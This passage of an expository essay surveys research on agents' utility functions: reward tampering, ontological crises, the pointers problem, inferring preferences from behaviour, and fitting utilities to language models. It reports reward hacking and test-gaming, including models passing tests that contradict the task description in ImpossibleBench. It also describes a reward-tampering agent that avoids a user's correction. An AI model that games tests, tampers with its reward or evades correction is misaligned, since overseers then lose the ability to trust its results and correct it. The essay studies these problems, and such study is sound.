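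Ring and Orseau conclude that every agent except the knowledge-seeking one is interested only in some inner value, not in the world itself. That follows from how they defined the agents. The goal-seeking agent's utility depends only on its observations, so it is in the same position as the machine with the blue card. They present most of their results as informal arguments, not proofs. But their comparison shows that the problem isn't limited to rewards, since an agent with a goal but no reward signal can still prefer to deceive itself.

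In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways a machine can tamper with its reward. It can change the function that calculates the reward or feed that function false information. They illustrate both with a simple game in which the machine pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and the designers want diamonds in the goal area.

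In one version, the reward function wrongly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user will correct it if the machine passes by, but the machine can also change the sign of either number itself. With two rocks and one diamond, the correct function would give at most 1 at each step, and the faulty one gives at most 2. A machine that maximises the reward it receives sets both numbers to +1, collects everything and gets 3.

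One remedy is to have the machine judge all its plans by its current reward function. It then gains nothing by making both numbers positive, because diamonds are still bad according to its current function. But if it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the machine plan as if it would always keep its current function. It then has no reason to seek or avoid the correction, and in their example it passes the user and collects diamonds as intended.

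In another version, the machine can stick fake diamonds onto its view of the grid, like pictures taped to a camera lens. For this case, Everitt and colleagues recommend Hibbard's approach, which bases rewards on what the machine believes about the grid. This works only if the machine's observations sometimes reveal where the real diamonds are and the reward function can read its beliefs correctly.

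These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. For example, the reward function must not affect the world except through the machine's actions. If others could see the function, the machine might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The remedies also protect whatever function the machine has. A machine that values rocks, or world 6, can be as safe from tampering as one that values diamonds, so resistance to tampering is no evidence that the utility function contains the right features.

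### Scores that stop tracking ability

Recent language models have made a milder version of this problem common. Engineers train and test them with automatic scores, and a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This often involves exploiting a badly designed score rather than altering the scoring system, so much of it falls outside what Everitt and colleagues count as tampering. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, for example, the critic won debates by writing longer criticisms.

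When a programming task's tests agree with its written description, nobody can tell from the results which of them a model is following. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests so that they contradicted the description. A model that followed the description would fail, so any pass meant that the model had satisfied the tests and violated the description. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

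Researchers who use such scores to measure ability face a related difficulty when models cheat. A score is a variable that is supposed to track ability, and it may pass Armstrong's test among models that attempt the tasks honestly, but cheating falls outside that set of environments. Researchers may miss an ability the model has if they count a cheat as a failure, or credit the model with an ability it lacks if they count the cheat as a success.

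A model that cheats does not necessarily value its score. It may have learned habits that earned high scores in training without representing scores.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Learning can still cause problems for an agent that values a feature of the world and never tampers. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a machine might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and, after further training, record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that takes these numbers as input would then give the opposite recommendation, though nothing in the world has changed.

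de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers larger changes. His agent knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its utility function refers to things that its new theory may not mention, and until it finds a translation it can't evaluate any plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent could avoid such crises by valuing only its own sensations, since those don't depend on any theory, but he rejects this because designers usually care about the world outside the agent.

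His solution is to translate each state in the new theory into one or more states in the old one, with probabilities, and then use the old utilities. He looks for the translation that brings the two theories' predictions closest together, both about the results of actions and about what the agent will see.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the one at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five cells. The best translation his program found was roughly this:

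| New cell | Old cell | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to be in the third of the four cells, cell 4 would now be worth 1 and cell 3 about 0.5.

The example also shows a weakness of exhaustive lists. The old utilities, 0, 0, 0 and 1, fit equally well with wanting to be at the right-hand end and wanting to be three steps from the left-hand end. These are the same place in a corridor of four cells, but not in a corridor of five. De Blanc's method chose the right-hand end because the agent can see the ends but can't count its distance from them at a glance. The method wouldn't have had to guess if the agent had stored "the right-hand end" as its goal. If the agent had only stipulated four numbers, no fact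 about its values would make either answer correct.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It assumes that the agent keeps the same senses and movements, and it would take too long to run on a large theory. His program also found several different translations, depending on where it began searching, and he reports the best of ten attempts.

### What human values point to

The same difficulty arises with people's values when someone else has to act on them. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that we value things we can't observe directly and have to infer, such as other people's happiness. We want those people to be happy, whether or not we believe they are. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, and never find out.

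Suppose an AI tries to learn our values by showing us pictures of possible worlds and asking us to rank them. We rank a world low if we notice news reports of mass graves in its picture, and higher if the killings happen out of sight. The AI may then learn that we want atrocities kept out of the news. It would be optimizing for how good we think a world is, much as the machine with the card optimized for what its camera showed.

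It is hard to tell the AI to satisfy the values and not the estimates. Wentworth asks what it should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI uses that person's picture of the world, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own, "ghost" may refer to nothing. The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, if any, correspond to the things in a person's picture of it, and what "correspond" means.

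In many cases, there is a good account of how a utility function can track something in the world. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with very different ideas would notice that trees form a repeating pattern, because we can learn about other trees by examining one. Armstrong's test relies on the same sort of regularity. Kosoy suggests that an agent could value people and treat physics as a more detailed account of how they behave. This would also work in these cases, because people and trees remain recognisable when our physics improves.

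Ghosts are different, because better physics doesn't give us a more detailed account of them. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts might drop the part of her utility function that concerned them. She might instead decide that she had cared about the wishes of the dead, or the comfort of the living. If she thought that happy ghosts, respected wishes and comforted relatives always went together, each choice is consistent with everything she wanted while she believed in ghosts. Unless something else in her psychology favours one of them, she will have to stipulate an answer, even though her original values depended on something she sincerely believed existed.

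## Reading a utility function off an agent

Someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide that she had always cared about the wishes of the dead, or that she had cared about the comfort of the living. A friend could try to find out which is truer by watching what she does next. If she keeps a promise to her dead grandmother when no living relative will ever know, the first description fits her better.

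Interpretationists think an agent's behaviour does more than provide evidence about its utility function; it helps determine what that function is. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. An agent's utility function is then part of the combination of beliefs and utilities that best explains what it does. Armstrong's test involves finding a symbol inside the agent and checking what it tracks, but an interpretationist doesn't need to find one. Lederman and Mahowald point out that very simple creatures could have desires on this view, whether or not they are conscious or intelligent.

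If we divide outcomes finely enough, we can find a utility function to fit any behaviour. A good explanation therefore has to do more than fit the behaviour, and we need to know what makes one explanation better than another.

### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent likes or dislikes what it pursues, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns R into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. It also contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

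Suppose a woman can visit her friends or stay at home, and she visits them. At least three combinations of planner and reward function explain this:

| Planner | Reward for visiting | Reward for staying at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 2 | 0 | visits |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −2 | 0 | visits |
| Visits, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | visits |

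In the first row, she likes company and knows how to get it. In the second, she hates company and always does what she likes least. In the third, she doesn't care either way.

Watching an agent for longer wouldn't settle which reward function she has. For any reward function R, the action with the highest R is always the action with the lowest −R, so a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R do the same thing in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Even then, every possible reward function is compatible with her policy, because we can pair any of them with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy.

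This matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Suppose an assistant has to choose for her and knows that one action is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but not which is which. If it picks an action, she may end up 2 worse off than she could have been, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, whichever action she prefers. No strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

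### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, so we might choose the simplest combination of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both parts.

By this measure, the explanation that the agent loves company is about as complex as the explanation that it hates company, because reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner reverse it back adds only a few instructions.

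Some absurd explanations of an agent's behavior are among the simplest. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's policy is a million bits long. Any correct explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. If the instruction to do this takes 100 bits, a correct explanation must be at least 999,900 bits long, because a shorter one would give us a program for the policy of less than a million bits. One correct explanation is that the agent has no preferences and just follows its policy. This takes a million bits for the policy and perhaps another 100 to say that the rewards are zero, so it is within about 200 bits of the minimum.

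Another trivial explanation is a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. We explained the man who boiled his watch the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable explanation would be longer than these. It would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle which of her choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that. When psychologists asked people which choices in Allais's lotteries were rational, for example, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

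The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This restriction seems fair, since building the right answer into the language would only hide the assumption.

People often agree on how to interpret one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

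We might also infer an agent's utility function from its internal workings. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only a pair of tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. If she is running a program, we can read it to find out which. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below a half.

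But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. So even when we can read the program, we still have to determine what its symbols represent.

### Natural desires

David Lewis proposed another constraint in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He recognised that perverse combinations of beliefs and desires can fit a person's behaviour as well as sensible ones, and held that we should favour contents that follow natural divisions between things. For example, we should say that someone wants a long life, not that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis thought this constraint was part of what gives a desire one content rather than another, not a discovery about human psychology.

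We can't tell from naturalness alone whether the woman likes company, because avoiding company is about as natural a goal as seeking it. But Lewis also wanted interpretations to make people roughly rational, which rules out an interpretation on which she always does what she likes least. Naturalness then counts heavily against the reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does, since those actions may have nothing else in common. We would still have to assume that she wants something, because if she were indifferent to everything, nothing she did would be a mistake. We also can't assume that people never make mistakes, because we would then conclude that a chess player who misses a winning move wanted to miss it.

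Whether Lewis's rule excludes a special case depends on whether it affects behaviour. Suppose a woman born on a Thursday tries to prolong her life. Her actions could not reveal whether her desire has an exception for people born on Mondays, so on Lewis's view she simply wants a long life, and there is no hidden fact that she wants something stranger. Now suppose a woman born on a Monday goes to great trouble to die at the end of an even-numbered week. A plain desire for a long life does not explain what she does, and we should accept the exception if no more natural desire does.

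So for choices that an agent could face, the rule counts against ascribing exceptions but doesn't forbid it. If someone keeps choosing the painful world 6 over the painless world 2, we should first look for another feature that might explain her choice, such as her friends' kindness. If we find none, we have to ascribe the exception.

One objection is that naturalness is obscure. Lewis thought that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of physics are. A definition of long life in terms of particles would be enormous, and a clause about Mondays would add little to its length. The current in a wire would be much more natural than happiness, so if naturalness counted for too much, we would have to interpret people as wanting currents in their nerves. We could adopt a standard of naturalness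 closer to human interests, but then we would be relying on what we already expect people to want, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Another objection is that some agents may really have odd desires, like the man who wanted a saucer of mud. We can ask a person about such desires, but a machine can have oddities that never appear in its behaviour. Suppose an engineer writes the clause about Mondays into a machine's program and starts the machine on a Thursday. Its behaviour suggests that it wants to keep running as long as possible, but its program contains the exception. It seems better to count the exception as part of the machine's goal, since the engineer would need to know about it before installing the same program in a machine that starts on a Monday.

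### Probabilities for utility functions

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts with an agent's physical structure and doesn't insist on a single interpretation. He imagines a world made of cells that change according to fixed rules, where nobody has marked which patterns are agents. For any pattern of cells s and utility function u, he asks how probable it is that someone who chose s was trying to maximise u. Bayes' theorem gives

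P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is the probability of the utility function before we look at the pattern, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simpler functions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick this pattern. It is higher if the pattern serves the goal well, and lower if many other patterns would serve it equally well. This is why we don't usually say that things want to increase entropy (disorder). Almost everything increases it, so a chooser with that goal would have little reason to pick this pattern over others.

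Suppose a greenhouse has a machine that closes the roof when it rains. We consider two goals, keeping the plants dry and keeping them dry except on 1 May, and give them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 because the second is more complicated. Then we open the machine and find a calendar that keeps the roof open on 1 May. If a designer with the simple goal would have built this machine with probability 1 in a million, and a designer with the exception in mind with probability 1 in 1,000, the odds are

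0.01 × 0.001 : 0.99 × 0.000001

or about 10 to 1 in favour of the exception. If there had been no calendar and the machine had suited both goals equally well, the odds would have stayed at 99 to 1 against it.

This calculation shows that a utility function with a special case can be penalised for it and still score highest. The calculation also uses the machine's internal workings, so we would discover the calendar even if we never saw the machine in May. But it still relies on normative assumptions. Oesterheld excludes the perfect minimiser by assuming that the chooser is roughly rational, and he accepts that the starting probabilities are subjective.

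He also denies that there is a true utility function to which the probabilities refer, since the physical structure is all there is. He therefore defines a pattern's welfare as the average of all the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose rain on the plants on 1 May is worth 1 under the utility function with the exception and −1 under the one without it. If the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the exception, the rain is worth about 0.82 to the machine. This average is useful for weighing one agent's interests against another's, but it may not match any goal that anyone would ascribe to the machine.

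### When several quantities fit

Sometimes we know what someone's value is about, but not which of several quantities it refers to. Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that "well-being" was once like this. The economist John Harsanyi claimed his theorems supported utilitarianism, because they made the overall good a sum of people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he hadn't shown these utilities measure well-being.

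The objection assumes that well-being already had its own scale. The traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose the cities are also good for him in that order. By his preferences between lotteries, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. But if we instead count barely noticeable improvements, and find ten between Amsterdam and Bangkok and ten between Bangkok and Cardiff, Bangkok is only halfway.

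The choice of scale can change what a utilitarian should do. If two people are both like this traveller, we could send both to Bangkok, or one to Cardiff and one to Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the lottery scale gives a total of 1.5 for sending both to Bangkok and 1 for splitting them, so we should send both to Bangkok. On the scale of noticeable improvements, both totals are 1, so neither option is better.

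Greaves tentatively concludes that the way people used "well-being" before decision theory did not determine which of these quantities it meant. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose one, and his critics were arguing about the meaning of a word. Her argument leaves room for stipulation, but not case by case. Harsanyi chose one method of measurement for everyone and every outcome, and it had to respect the existing ranking, so nobody could use it to move world 6 to the top.

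### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have recently tried to read utilities off language models, though it wasn't obvious that the models had any. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argued in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that such models meet key conditions for having internal representations, but answered only tentatively whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

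Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this stability in 23 models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and made each model choose between two at a time. They usually asked each question ten times, swapping the order of the options to cancel any bias towards the first or second. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some, concentrating on pairs that seemed close in utility.

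They then fitted a separate utility to each outcome. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts the gap between the averages, measured in units of typical fluctuation, into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

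The larger models had more consistent preferences. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

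One of the disturbing results was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may not make the same choices.

There is reason to be cautious about this consistency, because even the best models sometimes stuck with option A, or with option B, when the outcomes were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as indifference, and showed that averaging over both orders of the outcomes made the fitted utilities much more accurate. But a model that had no attitude to the outcomes, or had not understood the question, could answer the same way, so treating its answers as a 50–50 preference is a choice about how to interpret them.

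A fitted list also can't contain cycles. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three of the 500 outcomes, so a rate just below 1% would still allow some 200,000 cycles that the list leaves out. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that systems that work by predicting the next word are bound to have intransitive preferences, which would expose them to money pumps. If he is right, no utility function will fit such a model perfectly, even if cycles are rare.

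### From a fitted list to features

The 500 fitted utilities are an exhaustive list. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately assumed nothing about why a model ranked the outcomes as it did. A good fit therefore shows that the model's choices are orderly, but not that they depend on any feature, since the choices of the agent who got her utilities by rolling dice would also fit well.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. As a model reads a description of an outcome, it produces long strings of numbers called activations. The researchers trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the separate utilities did.

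A probe is a step towards a rule, because it calculates utilities from something the outcomes have in common inside the model. The best test of a probe is whether it predicts the utilities of outcomes it wasn't trained on, because a weighted sum of several thousand activations can usually reproduce any 500 numbers exactly, even random ones.

Even a probe that passed this test wouldn't show that the model's choices depend on what the probe detects. We had the same problem with the machine that knew the colour of the walls but valued a blue image. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a broader doubt about reading beliefs and desires off a model's internal states, and proposes starting with behaviour instead.

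Sometimes Mazeika and colleagues did replace the list with a rule. For quantities of a good X, such as lives in a particular country, they fitted

U(N) = a · ln N + b

where N is the number of units and a and b are constants for that good. The curve often fitted very closely, and they left out cases where it didn't. Two constants now cover every quantity, including quantities nobody asked about, so this utility function depends on a feature in a way that we can test. The feature doesn't make it sensible. On this curve, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

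When several features occur together, like the coffee and the red cups in Schwarz's example, it is harder to tell which one explains a preference. A model that favours lives in one country might be responding to nationality or to something it associates with the country, such as wealth or the kinds of news stories in which the country appears.

The short descriptions make this worse. "You receive a kayak" is true in many possible worlds, so the number for it resembles a value in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which averages over the ways an event could happen. Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger models' value for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of their values for wins by individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was. So if the number for an outcome changes, the model may have changed what it values or only what it expects.

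To separate these possibilities, we would have to write longer descriptions that differ in one respect at a time. For example, we could change only the country and keep the number of lives, the people's ages and incomes, and the cause of danger the same. If the preference held across many such comparisons, nationality would be a good explanation of it. If it appeared in only one description and nothing we varied explained it, we would have found something like the entry for world 6.
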